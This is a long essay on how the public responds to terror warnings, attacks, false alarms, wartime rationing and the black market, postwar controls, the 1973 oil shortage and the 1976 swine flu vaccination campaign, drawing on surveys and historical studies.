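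In January 2011, the government announced that it would replace its colour-coded terror alerts (Thomas and Ryan, 2011, *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*). According to a public guide from the Southern Nevada Health District, each alert in the new system describes a particular threat, gives any available detail about the place or type of target, and suggests steps people can take. Warnings can also carry an expiry date. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued in June during the conflict with Iran, was due to expire in September.

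Waiting for specific information makes warnings rarer. Grossman described the new system as silent throughout its first four years. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticized the lack of any formal alert to Americans by the second day of new American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Holding back uncertain warnings avoids some false alarms, but people may take a government's silence to mean that they are safe.

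### Did the warnings change minds?

The sociologist Robb Willer counted 26 times between February 2001 and May 2004 when a federal agency reported an increased threat of terrorism, and compared them with 131 Gallup polls. Willer found that warnings consistently raised President Bush's approval rating, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk*. A summary quoted by the political blogger Benen gives the average rise as 2.75 percentage points. Willer attributes the rise to the solidarity people feel under threat.

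According to Benen's summary, the rise lasted about a week, but Willer told reporters that he could not measure how long it lasted. Benen also writes that Willer allowed for major events such as the September 11 attacks and the capture of Saddam Hussein. Other news in the same week as a warning could still have affected the polls.

In *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, Davis and Silver (2004) used national and Michigan surveys that were under way when six official warnings were issued. They asked people how concerned they were that the United States would suffer another attack within three months. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose by an average of five percentage points in the six days after a warning, excluding the one that came with the ultimatum to Iraq in March 2003. By the seventh day it was back to its earlier level. Bush's approval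 rose distinctly only in March 2003, when he was also taking the country to war.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Each Michigan survey interviewed about 1,000 people over four to six weeks, so perhaps 140 to 210 of those interviews took place in the six days after a warning. Even with five surveys combined, a rise of 2.75 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Warnings may have given Bush a small, brief boost, but a government could not rely on such a boost to keep restrictions popular.

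The February 2003 warning prompted Americans to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows, yet it was the only warning that did not significantly raise concern. Davis and Silver could not explain this, and the small number of interviews may have hidden a real increase. Still, these purchases show what the most worried people did, and the rest of the country may have been much calmer.

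### Deadly attacks and foiled plots

An attack gives people much stronger evidence of danger than a warning does. From 2004 to 2014, the British Election Study asked about 1,300 people online each month whether the risk of terrorism to British citizens was getting better or worse. Deadly attacks took place during that time in London in July 2005, at Glasgow airport in June 2007, and in London again in May 2013, when two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby. Researchers could compare answers from the 30 days before each attack with answers from the four months after it.

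The share of respondents who said the risk was getting worse rose from about 52% before the attacks to more than 75% in the first few days afterwards. It fell after the first month but was still above its earlier level 120 days on. People also reported more negative feelings about terrorism, especially anger.

Most of the lasting change came from the London bombings, which had many victims and stayed in the news for a long time. Perceived risk and negative feelings remained high for the full four months after the bombings. The Glasgow attack and Rigby's murder caused a similar jump in the first week, but perceived risk and negative feelings began to fall within a month and then returned to about their old levels.

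The same surveys covered three widely reported foiled plots against aircraft, in 2006, 2009 and 2010. In the first week, perceived risk rose by roughly 15 points, compared with 25 after the deadly attacks. For the rest of the first month the rise was about a quarter as large, and then it disappeared. People felt slightly more anger and disgust, but no more fear or unease.

A foiled plot is some of the best evidence officials can offer that an unseen danger is real, because they may have suspects and explosives to show. Yet a foiled plot alarmed the British public for only a few weeks, and American warnings without such evidence raised concern for less than a week. The public can therefore be less worried after a foiled plot than it would have been after an attack.

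The comparison covers only three attacks and three foiled plots, and the plots differed from the attacks in more than their outcome. Because of the question's wording, someone who thought the risk was high but no longer rising would answer "the same", so the decline does not prove that people felt safe. They may have got used to a higher level of danger.

### Do people become numb to attacks?

News headlines have suggested that repeated attacks have made Western publics numb. Psychologists call this desensitisation, meaning that people react less strongly to something as they get used to it. Much of the evidence for it comes from research on violent films and video games, which people may see every day. Terrorist attacks are much rarer and differ more from one another.

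An updated version of Godefroidt's meta-analysis tests the idea for Islamist terrorism in Western democracies. It contains 837 estimates of how terrorism affects rallying and other political attitudes, from 170 studies conducted between 2001 and 2019.

The results give little support to desensitisation. The effects shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, but the decline was close to zero after adjustment for country, number of deaths and research method. Adjusting for country matters because effects tend to be larger in the United States, where 63% of the studies from before 2005 took place but only 22% of later ones. The number of earlier attacks, whether in the same country or across the West, also made little difference.

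Two similar attacks near London Bridge, in June 2017 and November 2019, allowed a closer comparison. Both happened during general election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that compared their views with the parties' policies. The researchers compared people who used the site in the one to three days before each attack with those who used it in the same number of days after.

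After the 2017 attack, support for tough security policies was 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations higher, enough to move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 56th or 58th percentile. Britain had been attacked at Westminster less than three months earlier and in Manchester two weeks earlier, so people had not become too numb to react. After the 2019 attack, the increase was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, but the security questions were worded somewhat differently, and most of the gaps between the two attacks' effects were not statistically significant. Both attacks had almost the same effect on how English people felt, which the website measured with identical questions.

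These results make widespread numbness unlikely in Western democracies, at least in political attitudes. They don't show whether people took as many precautions after later attacks, or whether the effects wore off sooner. Attacks may also have been too rare for people to get used to them. Godefroidt originally found almost no connection between terrorism and rallying in Israel, which would fit desensitisation where violence is more frequent, but Israelis may have had other reasons not to rally.

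### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Evidence about desensitisation to attacks cannot settle whether governments lose credibility by "crying wolf". Attacks confirm that the danger is real, whereas false alarms give people a reason to doubt whoever raised them. Someone who is as shocked by the tenth bombing as by the first could still ignore a warning after nine false alarms.

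The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory by warning volunteers that they would receive an electric shock. In the experiments he describes, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz measured fear separately from protective behaviour, because a person who is less frightened after a false alarm may still take precautions. Laboratory experiments leave out much of what matters with a public warning, such as whether people trust the government and what their neighbours are doing.

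Tornado warnings are a more realistic test, since about three-quarters of American ones have been false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people in places with a higher recent rate of false alarms. In Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, the weather forecaster James Spann is convinced that people died in 2011 because of false alarms.

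*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached a different conclusion, using a survey in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

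Simmons and Sutter's result deserves serious weight because deaths and injuries are a better measure than survey answers. But places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may have both more false alarms and less time to prepare for real storms. Lim and colleagues' finding also raises the question of how a false-alarm rate could make people complacent if they do not know what it is. They may remember the last few warnings without accurately knowing the overall rate. False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence does not support the idea that people stop listening after a fixed number of them.

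In January 2018 an official alert mistakenly told people in Hawaii that a missile was on its way. According to UCI News, a study of more than a million tweets by people who probably lived there found that the alert made many people anxious and that their anxiety could persist after they learned the alarm was false. So a false alarm can make people more anxious rather than complacent. The tweets cannot show whether these people would take shelter after the next alert.

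Davis and Silver found no sign that Americans were ignoring terrorism warnings by mid-2004. The last two warnings they could measure, in May 2003 and May 2004, raised concern more than earlier ones had. Davis and Silver suggest that these warnings were more shocking because concern had been low and no obvious event had prompted them. Terrorism warnings may also avoid the "cry wolf" problem for longer than tornado warnings because they are hard to prove false. Residents can see that a tornado has not arrived, but when a terrorism alert ends without an attack, the alert itself might have prevented one.

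The same uncertainty makes it easy to suspect officials of other motives. In late May 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that al-Qaeda was "almost ready to attack", but the alert level stayed at yellow, and two days later he and the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, issued a milder statement. Some journalists asked whether the first announcement was politically motivated. On 1 August, days after the Democratic convention, Ridge announced an unusually specific alert for financial districts and credited the intelligence behind it to President Bush's leadership. People who already thought the government was using fear to win votes had a reason to discount even an accurate warning.

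An alert can also lose its effect without anyone proving it wrong. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), all flights were still on orange alert more than four years after the foiled plot of August 2006. By then, passengers could not tell from the colour whether flying was riskier than it had been a year earlier.

### Liberty in exchange for security

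In Davis and Silver's national survey, which began two months after September 11, many people were willing to give up some civil liberties to be safer. Concern about another attack on the country predicted this willingness better than concern about personal safety did. People may therefore accept restrictions against a danger they don't expect to face themselves, as long as they believe it threatens their country.

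A power such as monitoring private messages also requires political trust, because citizens cannot see how officials use it. Davis and Silver's approval figures suggest that fear does not necessarily make people think better of those in power. In the winter after the attacks, 93% of people very concerned about terrorism approved of Bush, compared with 76% of those not at all concerned. In Michigan in the spring of 2004, 29% of the very concerned gave Bush's performance a good rating, compared with 59% of the unconcerned.

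The change of direction is more informative than the percentages, which are not comparable because the two surveys asked different questions of different populations. Greater worry among Democrats does not fully explain the change. In Michigan, people more concerned about terrorism were still less likely to intend to vote for Bush after Davis and Silver took account of party, ideology, the economy and foreign policy. They argue that fear can turn people against a leader whose earlier decisions seem to have gone wrong. Frightened people may therefore want protection without having much confidence in the government that provides it, as many did in England in January 2021.

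### Why security measures outlasted the alarm

Public concern soon faded after most warnings, but many of the accompanying security measures stayed. When the Department of Homeland Security lowered the alert for financial districts in November 2004, it said permanent protection was in place there. When it ended the red alert for British flights in August 2006, it kept the ban on liquids in hand luggage. The GAO had already found that most federal agencies operated at a high level of security whatever the alert colour.

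Airport screening takes little of any one person's time. A passenger may queue for 20 minutes and throw away a bottle of water, but most people do this only a few times a year. It is an inconvenience people can get used to, like wearing a mask and unlike avoiding friends and family.

Most people lose no time to surveillance and rarely notice it. The authorities may search someone's phone records without that person ever finding out, so surveillance causes no daily annoyance that could turn into opposition. Passengers do notice screening, but they can also see that everyone else in the queue has to go through it. Under Levi's theory of contingent consent, this should make them more willing to accept it.

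Airport checks and electronic surveillance also require cooperation from far fewer people than a lockdown does. Airport staff check passengers at a single point, and anyone who refuses misses the flight. Much electronic surveillance needs only the cooperation of phone and internet companies.

Officials also had little incentive to relax the rules. The 2009 task force noted that the department found it institutionally difficult to lower an alert. Officials can expect blame if they remove a precaution shortly before an attack, but keeping an unnecessary one mostly wastes other people's time.

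The danger had not gone away, and a new attack can renew support for security measures, as the London Bridge attacks show, so the ease of complying cannot be the whole explanation. But a measure's survival is weak evidence of public consent when most people don't have to do anything and have little to notice. A surveillance programme can continue for years after the public has forgotten it exists, while a ban on visiting friends would fail within weeks if people stopped obeying it.

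## Why did wartime rationing hold, and where did it fail?

Unlike airport checks, food rationing affected almost every British household every week, and it lasted from January 1940 until July 1954. During the war most people supported it and largely kept to it. Discontent grew after Germany and Japan had surrendered, which shows how support for a demanding measure can weaken once the original danger has gone.

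### How the British system worked

Before the war, Britain imported more than half its meat and about 70% of its cheese, sugar, cereals and fats. During the war, Germany tried to sink the ships carrying this food. If the government had left the resulting shortage to the market, prices would have risen until poorer families went without.

For most rationed foods, people had to register with a particular shop, which received enough for its registered customers. The shopkeeper sold each customer a fixed amount and removed or cancelled a coupon in their ration book. This made it hard to collect the same ration from two shops and left the shopkeeper with little spare food to sell outside the ration.

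Supplies of tinned goods and some other foods were too small or irregular for a fixed ration. From late 1941, buying these foods took points as well as money, and each person received a monthly allowance of points to spend on whichever of them they liked. The Ministry of Food could raise the number of points needed for a food that was selling out and lower it for one that was not.

Price control capped what shops could charge, but it worked badly without rationing. The Ministry of Information collected reports of public feeling from around the country. Its *Home Intelligence Weekly Report No. 35* (1941) records complaints that goods vanished from the shops once their prices were fixed, and that "the maximum price at once becomes the minimum price".

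In June 1941 the government extended rationing to clothes, giving everyone 66 coupons a year. A woman's dress took 11. The government told the public in an official notice, *Rationing of Clothing, Cloth and Footwear from June 1* (1941), that "Rationing is the way to get fair shares". According to *Clothes Rations*, a newspaper report from June 1941, a suit costing more than £12 took as many coupons as one costing £2 10s. People soon noticed that the expensive suit would last twice as long.

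### What people thought of it

The Wartime Social Survey, a government organisation, sent trained interviewers to people's homes and workplaces. Its summary, *Attitudes to Rationing*, reports that all 4,577 people who answered a question about food rationing in early 1942 approved of it in principle.

Such complete agreement is hard to believe. Interviewers asked 2,047 adults the same question that June, and the Wartime Social Survey's *Food Rationing (i)* classed 53.8% as approving of the idea, 26.7% as having no criticism and 14.4% as dissatisfied. The earlier figure probably counted everyone who did not attack the principle, including people who complained that they were not getting enough.

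In mid-1942, the Wartime Social Survey ran two surveys asking housewives about particular schemes. *Food Schemes (i)* asked 2,944 housewives which schemes should continue after the war. A few weeks later, *Food Schemes (ii)* asked another 2,530 whether they approved of each scheme.

| Scheme | Approve | Disapprove | Want it kept after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing | 91% | 4% | 49% |
| Points rationing | 86% | 7% | 50% |
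| Price control | 80% | 6% | 82% |
| National and priority milk | 77% | 8% | 61% |
| National Wheatmeal bread, a darker loaf | 52% | 35% | 31% |
| Oranges sold first to families with children under five | 47% | 39% | Not available |
| British Restaurants, which were state-run canteens | 40% | 4% | 37% |

People may have hesitated to criticise the government to one of its own interviewers during a war. But more than a third of these women said they disapproved of the bread or the orange scheme, so that hesitation cannot explain all of the approval for rationing.

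Of the 91% who approved of rationing, about seven in ten said it gave everyone a fair share, and most of the rest called it necessary or the best possible arrangement. Nearly all of the few who disapproved wanted more food. Only 0.2% of the whole sample disapproved because they thought rationing worked unfairly.

The orange scheme was much less popular. Nearly a quarter of mothers with a child under five disapproved of it, even though it served small children. The milk scheme also gave children priority, so that alone does not explain the disapproval. The Wartime Social Survey points out that the orange scheme was the only one without clear, watertight regulations. Those who disapproved said other people should have a share too. This complaint was stronger for oranges than for milk because many households got no oranges at all.

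An equal ration was also harder on some people than on others. In June 1942, 30% of workers in heavy industry were dissatisfied with food rationing, compared with 7.3% of professionals and managers. Each group had at most about 150 people, but the gap is too large to be chance. When asked which scarce food they would most like more of, 36% of workers in farming, mining and building chose meat, compared with 11% of housewives.

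Opposition to new schemes weakened as people got used to them. Disapproval of the orange scheme fell from 48.7% in December 1941 to 38.8% the following summer. Approval hardly changed, while the share of people with no firm opinion grew. The same may have happened with masks in 2020, which people wore more often as the months passed.

People could support rationing without much confidence in the government. The Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Division Weekly Report No. 75* (1942) found that in early March, a few weeks after Britain lost Singapore, people were more depressed than at any time since the war began. Many thought the government was "footling" in a desperate situation. Yet people were willing to make any sacrifice if the burden was "fairly borne by all", and they wanted leaders who gave orders instead of making appeals. As in England in January 2021, much of the discontent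 came from people who wanted the government to be stricter.

These reports rest on the impressions of regional officials, and the division warned that they recorded what people felt and should not be read as fact. They are more useful for showing what people complained about than for estimating how many complained.

### The black market

Stephen Taylor, the director of Home Intelligence, came to think that surveys were not enough to measure morale. He wrote in October 1941 that it must ultimately be measured "not by what a person thinks or says, but by what he does" (Mackay, *Half the Battle*, 2002).

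People's actual behaviour is harder to establish because illegal trade leaves few records. The historian Mark Roodhouse studied this trade in detail, and the London Review of Books' *Black Market Britain 1939-55* reviews his findings. Almost everyone broke the rules to some extent, but there was much less illegal trade than the opportunities allowed, and serious black marketeering was rare in most places. Northern Ireland, which had a land border with a neutral country, was one exception. One reader wrote to the magazine about a grandmother who later smuggled butter across that border under her hat.

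Other historians see less wartime solidarity. Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska's *Austerity in Britain* (2000) is the main history of the whole period of rationing, and its publisher's description refers to black markets that were "at times extensive". Smith (2002) says in a review, also titled *Austerity in Britain*, that the book's evidence undermines the belief that the war created social unity. Mackay accepts that looting, crime and class resentment occurred but thinks recent historians have exaggerated how typical they were.

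Part of the disagreement is about what to count. If nearly every family occasionally accepted an extra egg, most people broke the law, but most food still reached them through the ration. Roodhouse's account suggests that many people followed the principle of fair shares more closely than the regulations. The law required people to return spare coupons and forbade swapping them, but swapping tea for sugar took nothing from anyone else. People judged an offence more harshly if it deprived their neighbours or made somebody a profit.

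Officials enforcing rationing had to satisfy a public that wanted harsher punishment but disliked inspection. In March 1942 Home Intelligence reported rising anger about black markets and about magistrates who imposed "paltry sentences". Some of this anger was antisemitic. Yet when government researchers visited homes to weigh people's food, many householders mistook them for inspectors and compared them to the Gestapo.

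The government raised the maximum penalty that month to 14 years in prison. Fines now had to exceed the profit from the offence, according to The Spectator's *Stiffening-up* (1942). Hansard (1942), the record of Parliament, shows that when a minister was asked in June whether the penalties were working, he said it was too early to tell. The Board of Trade, which ran clothes rationing, was more confident. The Northern Advocate's *Gaol, Heavy Fines Stopping Black Market* (1942) reports that prosecutions fell by 500 between December and April, and attributes the success mainly to fear of prison and heavy fines.

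The fall in prosecutions is weak evidence that tougher penalties deterred people. Those penalties had been in force for only the last few weeks of that period, and prosecutions can also fall because officials catch fewer people. The Board had also introduced clothing coupons that were harder to forge, which made some offences more difficult whether or not people feared prison.

Prosecuting famous people may have helped more than long sentences. Ivor Novello, a star of musical theatre, went to prison for breaking the petrol rules, and newspapers covered the case widely. The government also publicised the king's and Winston Churchill's obedience to food rationing, although Churchill received gifts of caviar from Stalin. Expensive restaurants were a more awkward exception, because the rich could eat there without coupons. Workers could also eat without coupons in factory canteens and British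 Restaurants, which made the privilege easier to defend.

### How cheating can spread

Levi's theory of contingent consent predicts that people will obey while others do their share. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter works out what can happen when people have different thresholds, meaning the number of others they need to see act before they join in. His main example is a riot, but the model also fits rationing.

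Suppose 100 shoppers are deciding whether to buy food under the counter. The first will cheat even if nobody else does, so that shopper's threshold is 0. The second will cheat once one other person does, the third once two others do, and so on up to the last, who will cheat once the other 99 do. The first shopper's cheating brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and this continues until all 100 are cheating.

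If the second shopper's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first shopper still cheats, but nobody will follow just one cheat, so the other 99 stay honest.

Granovetter writes the process as

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people cheating at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. In the first group, once 1% are cheating, 2% have a threshold of 1% or lower, so cheating spreads. In the second group only 1% do, so it stops.

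The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds only a hundredth of a point apart. Yet a visitor would find one town full of cheats and the other full of honest citizens. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring what individuals are like from what a crowd does. By the same reasoning, little cheating in Britain would not prove that the British were unusually law-abiding.

The result also holds when the thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is just below 12.2, about six people end up joining in, but nearly everyone does if it is just above.

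Fair shares and visible enforcement could both raise people's thresholds for cheating. A shopper who thinks the ration is fair may need to see many neighbours cheat before feeling like a fool for obeying. A shopper who has read about Novello's imprisonment may wait until more people are cheating before taking the risk. Enforcement is also most effective while cheating is rare. If inspectors can catch five people a month, each cheat has a 50% chance of getting caught when there are ten cheats, but only a 5% chance when all 100 shoppers cheat.

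But changing one person's mind is unlikely to stop cheating from spreading in a real country. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people close to the tipping point in the bell-curve example. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone joining in, and the rest stalled. When people had an average 3% chance of acting against their thresholds, nearly everyone joined in every group within about 25 rounds, even though people could drop out. Somebody will eventually cheat on impulse and take the place of the reluctant second shopper, so a government would need to make many people more reluctant to cheat.

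Nobody measured the thresholds of wartime shoppers, so the model can show only how a black market might grow. It also assumes that people know how many others are cheating. Shoppers who buy under the counter are harder to count than rioters because they try not to be seen, so rumours of a black market could matter as much as its size. A well-known prosecution could then both deter and encourage cheating, because people would learn that cheats go to prison but also that someone they admired was cheating.

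The model allows only two choices, but Roodhouse found that people tolerated some offences and condemned others. Officials often ignored minor cheating, and the London Review of Books suggests that this flexibility may have kept the system from breaking. Letting people swap coupons could have prevented a serious black market if it reduced demand for stolen goods, or encouraged one if it taught people that the rules were optional. Prevention is more likely, because people distinguished swapping from profiteering.

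### Price control in the United States

The American equivalent of the British system was the Office of Price Administration (OPA), which controlled prices and rents and rationed scarce goods. According to Elrod's *Full Employment without Inflation*, it kept the price level largely stable. But official prices can hide evasion, because sellers can charge the legal price and provide less for it. Econlib, an online economics library, describes how producers added fat to hamburger meat and made chocolate bars smaller and with worse ingredients, while landlords spent less on maintaining rent-controlled flats.

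In a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, a free-market American think tank, the economic historian Hugh Rockoff warns that any estimate of the black market has a wide margin of error. But he thinks evasion was everywhere, since sellers managed to cheat even on simple products such as coal and petrol. The OPA had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators and thousands of part-time volunteers. Even at full strength, it had only about one investigator for every 27,000 Americans.

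The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who had worked in the enforcement department of the US Office of Price Administration (OPA), argued in *The Black Market* (1952) that ordinary businesses committed most of the violations. If so, the government's posters against black markets addressed only part of the problem, because shoppers could refuse to buy stolen petrol but might not know how much fat a butcher had added to the mince.

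Price controls can restrain inflation even if many sellers cheat a little, so evasion did not necessarily make the wartime controls a failure. Rockoff (1984) concludes in *Drastic Measures*, from American history since colonial times, that price controls can sometimes do more good than harm, particularly when temporary.

The London Review of Books says that wartime America was much less obedient than Britain, and links this to its distance from the fighting. That is plausible, but the countries' food supplies also differed. Britain imported much of its food through ports, where officials could keep track of it, while American meat came from farms spread across a continent. The trade across the Irish border also suggests that opportunity mattered, since people in Northern Ireland were closer to the war than most Americans. Without comparable figures for the two countries, it is impossible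 to say how much of the difference was due to patriotism.

### After the enemy had gone

British rationing became stricter after victory. In July 1946 the Labour government, elected a year earlier, rationed bread, which had been freely available throughout the war. Rationing it in wartime might have caused less trouble. In a national survey at the beginning of 1943, about 8% of people wanted bread rationed, but they thought it was plentiful and evidently did not expect to eat less of it themselves.

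After the war, the government justified rationing by the need to repair the economy, which meant exporting more and leaving less for people at home. Most people at first accepted this as temporary, but they grew impatient. The Dublin Review of Books' *Building Jerusalem* (2008) quotes friends of the writer Christopher Isherwood who told him, "this is worse than the war!"

Organised protest came largely from the middle class. The British Housewives' League, founded in June 1945, campaigned against rationing and had more than 70,000 members by 1948. The Conservatives had accepted the slogan "fair shares for all" in the wartime coalition with Labour, though one junior minister saw a "tinge of socialism" in it. In opposition, they blamed rationing for the black market and promised to remove controls.

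Working-class people seem to have turned against rationing later than middle-class people, and they had less reason to resent it. Early in the war, they consumed as little as 87% of the calories and 83% of the protein that middle-class people did, according to figures from Zweiniger-Bargielowska's book reproduced in the University of Oxford's *Rationing in Britain during World War II*. An equal ration at a controlled price took more from families who had been able to buy whatever they liked.

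*Wartime Rationing During World War II and the Effect of Public Opinion* attributes Labour's downfall to its failure to notice how people felt about rationing, and reports that the Conservatives gained 989 seats in county and municipal elections between 1945 and 1951. The general elections only partly support this explanation. Labour's majority fell from 146 seats in 1945 to five in 1950, and the Conservatives won in 1951. But Labour received over 200,000 more votes than the Conservatives that year and lost because of how those votes were distributed. Discontent with rationing may have decided a close election, but it did not make most of Labour's supporters abandon the party. The Conservatives did not end food rationing until July 1954.

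American controls collapsed much faster. The government had stopped rationing meat in November 1945 but still limited its price. *Roosevelt Signs the Emergency Price Control Act* (Braeman, 2023) notes that prices rose sharply when the authority of the Office of Price Administration (OPA) lapsed at the end of June 1946. Farmers rushed their animals to market to sell at the higher prices. Congress soon revived the OPA, and once meat prices were under control again, many farmers held their animals back and butchers ran out of meat. President Harry Truman abandoned the meat controls in mid-October. Three weeks later the Republicans won both houses of Congress.

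Meat was one of several issues in that election, and voters could blame the shortage on the controls or on the gap that had disrupted them. Without rationing, the legal price also did little to help customers whose butchers had no meat.

Duration was probably not the main reason wartime controls lost support. Americans rejected price control after about four years, while British rationing lasted more than 14, and opposition to new British food schemes weakened as the war went on. Duration may still have mattered indirectly, because people who accept a sacrifice for one more winter find it harder to accept when the government asks for it again the next year.

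Shortage is a better explanation, but it does not by itself explain the timing. People complained about small rations throughout the war and still supported the system. In 1942, 36% of housewives wanted rationing to stop when the war ended, and the only reason recorded was that some rations were too small. The same small ration seems to have become harder to defend in peacetime.

Party conflict fits the timing in both countries, but it is hard to tell whether politicians led public opinion or followed it. The Conservatives watched the opinion polls closely, so they may have attacked rationing because voters were already tired of it. Most likely, peace weakened the shared reason for sacrifice and freed the parties to compete over rationing, while continuing shortages gave people something to complain about. Peace alone does not explain the change, because people in Britain still accepted rationing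 in the first months after the war.

### How visible was the danger?

Hardly anyone in wartime Britain doubted that there was a war, but most people did not see ships being sunk in the Atlantic, the danger that made food rationing necessary. They relied on the government and newspapers to tell them how much food was getting through, just as people in 2020 relied on reports of Covid infections.

Support for rationing also did not depend on bombs falling nearby. In the summer of 1942, more than a year after the heaviest bombing of British cities, 91% of housewives approved of it. That January, the Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Weekly Report No. 67* (1942) had attributed some apathy to the distance of the fighting. But distance did not always reassure people. In June 1941 the people of Enniskillen, 90 miles from Belfast, were leaving town every night although no bomb had fallen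 there.

People could see the wartime shortage. They stood in the queues, and many remembered the high prices and under-the-counter deals of the First World War. Rationing also benefited them at once by guaranteeing their share. A shopper who handed over a coupon came home with butter, whereas a person who stayed at home in 2020 could not tell whether doing so had prevented an infection. Price control had an even clearer benefit for housewives, which helps explain why 82% wanted to keep it after the war, compared with 49% for rationing.

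The economic danger after 1945 was closer to an unseen threat. Shoppers could see empty shelves but not the shortage of foreign currency behind them. The Social History Portal's *Austerity in Britain*, a review of Zweiniger-Bargielowska's book, argues that rationing remained necessary partly because the government chose to spend on tobacco imports and on Britain's status as a world power. A shopper in 1947 could therefore believe what the government said about the currency crisis and still reasonably dispute the need to restrict food, thinking that the money should have gone on food instead.

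## What happens when people doubt the danger or never see it?

British shoppers could at least see that food was short. In the United States in the 1970s, officials asked people to act on an oil shortage that many thought the oil companies had contrived, an influenza epidemic that had not arrived, and a leak of invisible radiation. Twenty years later, governments and companies around the world spent heavily to repair a computer fault before it could do much damage.

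### The oil shortages

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. American drivers soon had trouble buying petrol but could not see how much oil the companies had in storage. According to Macmillan's *An Energy Pearl Harbor*, the introduction to a history of the crisis, about three-quarters of the public insisted the big oil companies had created an artificial shortage. Rumours spread that tankers were waiting offshore for prices to rise.

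The National Opinion Research Center in Chicago ran a weekly national survey during the oil embargo. *The Impact of the 1973-1974 Oil Embargo on the American Household* (Murray, Minor and colleagues, 1974) reports that only 8% of people said the energy shortage was not a problem. Most people therefore accepted that fuel was short, since even a contrived shortage leaves drivers without petrol, but they disputed the reason. On average, 40% held the federal government most responsible. For two weeks in late January, when the largest oil and gas companies disclosed high profits, more people blamed the companies than the government.

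President Richard Nixon went on television to ask people to save energy, and many did in small ways. The median household reported a daytime temperature of 68°F, about two degrees lower than the winter before. But people kept driving to work alone, and car pooling did not increase.

Murray and colleagues estimated that 41% of car owners would have cut their driving even if they had no trouble buying petrol, expected none and did not believe the shortage mattered. Among people who had trouble, expected trouble and believed the shortage mattered, 82% said they had cut it. Part of that difference was involuntary, because people who cannot buy petrol have to drive less. Belief is better tested among people who had bought petrol without difficulty. In January and February, 75% of those in this group who expected trouble in the next year said they were driving less, compared with 53% of those who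 did not. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a forecast people believe can change their behaviour before a shortage reaches them.

Officials sometimes made forecasts that were hard to believe. The government publicised fears that homes would go unheated, but fewer than 3% of homeowners with oil heating reported any difficulty with their last fuel purchase. Households with oil heating were also the most likely to have turned down their thermostats, so the fears may have been exaggerated or saving fuel may have helped.

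Support for particular measures changed quickly. Opposition to petrol rationing grew in early January, when senior officials spoke against it, and shrank again as more drivers ran into trouble. However, 73% preferred rationing to a higher price. Year-round daylight saving time, meant to save energy, had strong public support before it began in January, but afterwards most people said they disliked it. The survey question had also changed, from whether people approved of the plan to whether they liked the new law.

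The embargo ended in March 1974 and the queues disappeared, while the oil companies reported big jumps in profits. When President Jimmy Carter announced a new energy programme in April 1977, about half of Americans were convinced that there was no real shortage, and some 60% thought he was exaggerating, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Perceptions of the Energy Problem*. Yet 44% told Gallup that the energy problem was "very serious", almost the same as the 46% who had said so in January 1974. *Public and the energy problem*, a review of Gallup's polls from those years, found that concern peaked only briefly during the embargo and after Carter's message, and attributed much of the scepticism to contradictory messages. In July 1979, during a second shortage, Carter was still telling Americans on television that "The energy crisis is real", according to footage collected by Retro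 Report.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 laboratories found a new influenza virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. The government had to decide quickly whether to order vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

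The main insiders' account is *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed vaccinating the whole population, and Donald Millar helped to organise the campaign, so both had reason to defend it. The CDC argued in its memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford accepted the plan and announced it alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines.

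Then the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits. The government agreed, but Sencer and Millar think the public took the demand to mean that something was wrong with the vaccine. Newspapers put the cost at $1.9 billion when it was $137 million. Soon after the campaign began, three elderly people who had gotten their shots at the same clinic died. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but several states suspended vaccination for a time, Klein writes on the History channel's website.

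The campaign still vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, nearly a quarter of the population. Its monitoring then detected more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, about 450 vaccinated people developed it, or roughly one in 100,000. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway. With no swine flu in circulation, even a small risk was hard to justify, and officials stopped the campaign on 16 December.

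The number of people vaccinated is a poor measure of public belief, because the vaccine arrived late and the government withdrew it early. Sencer and Millar now regard Ford's press conference and the photographs of his vaccination as mistakes. They say many people came to think the programme was politically motivated.

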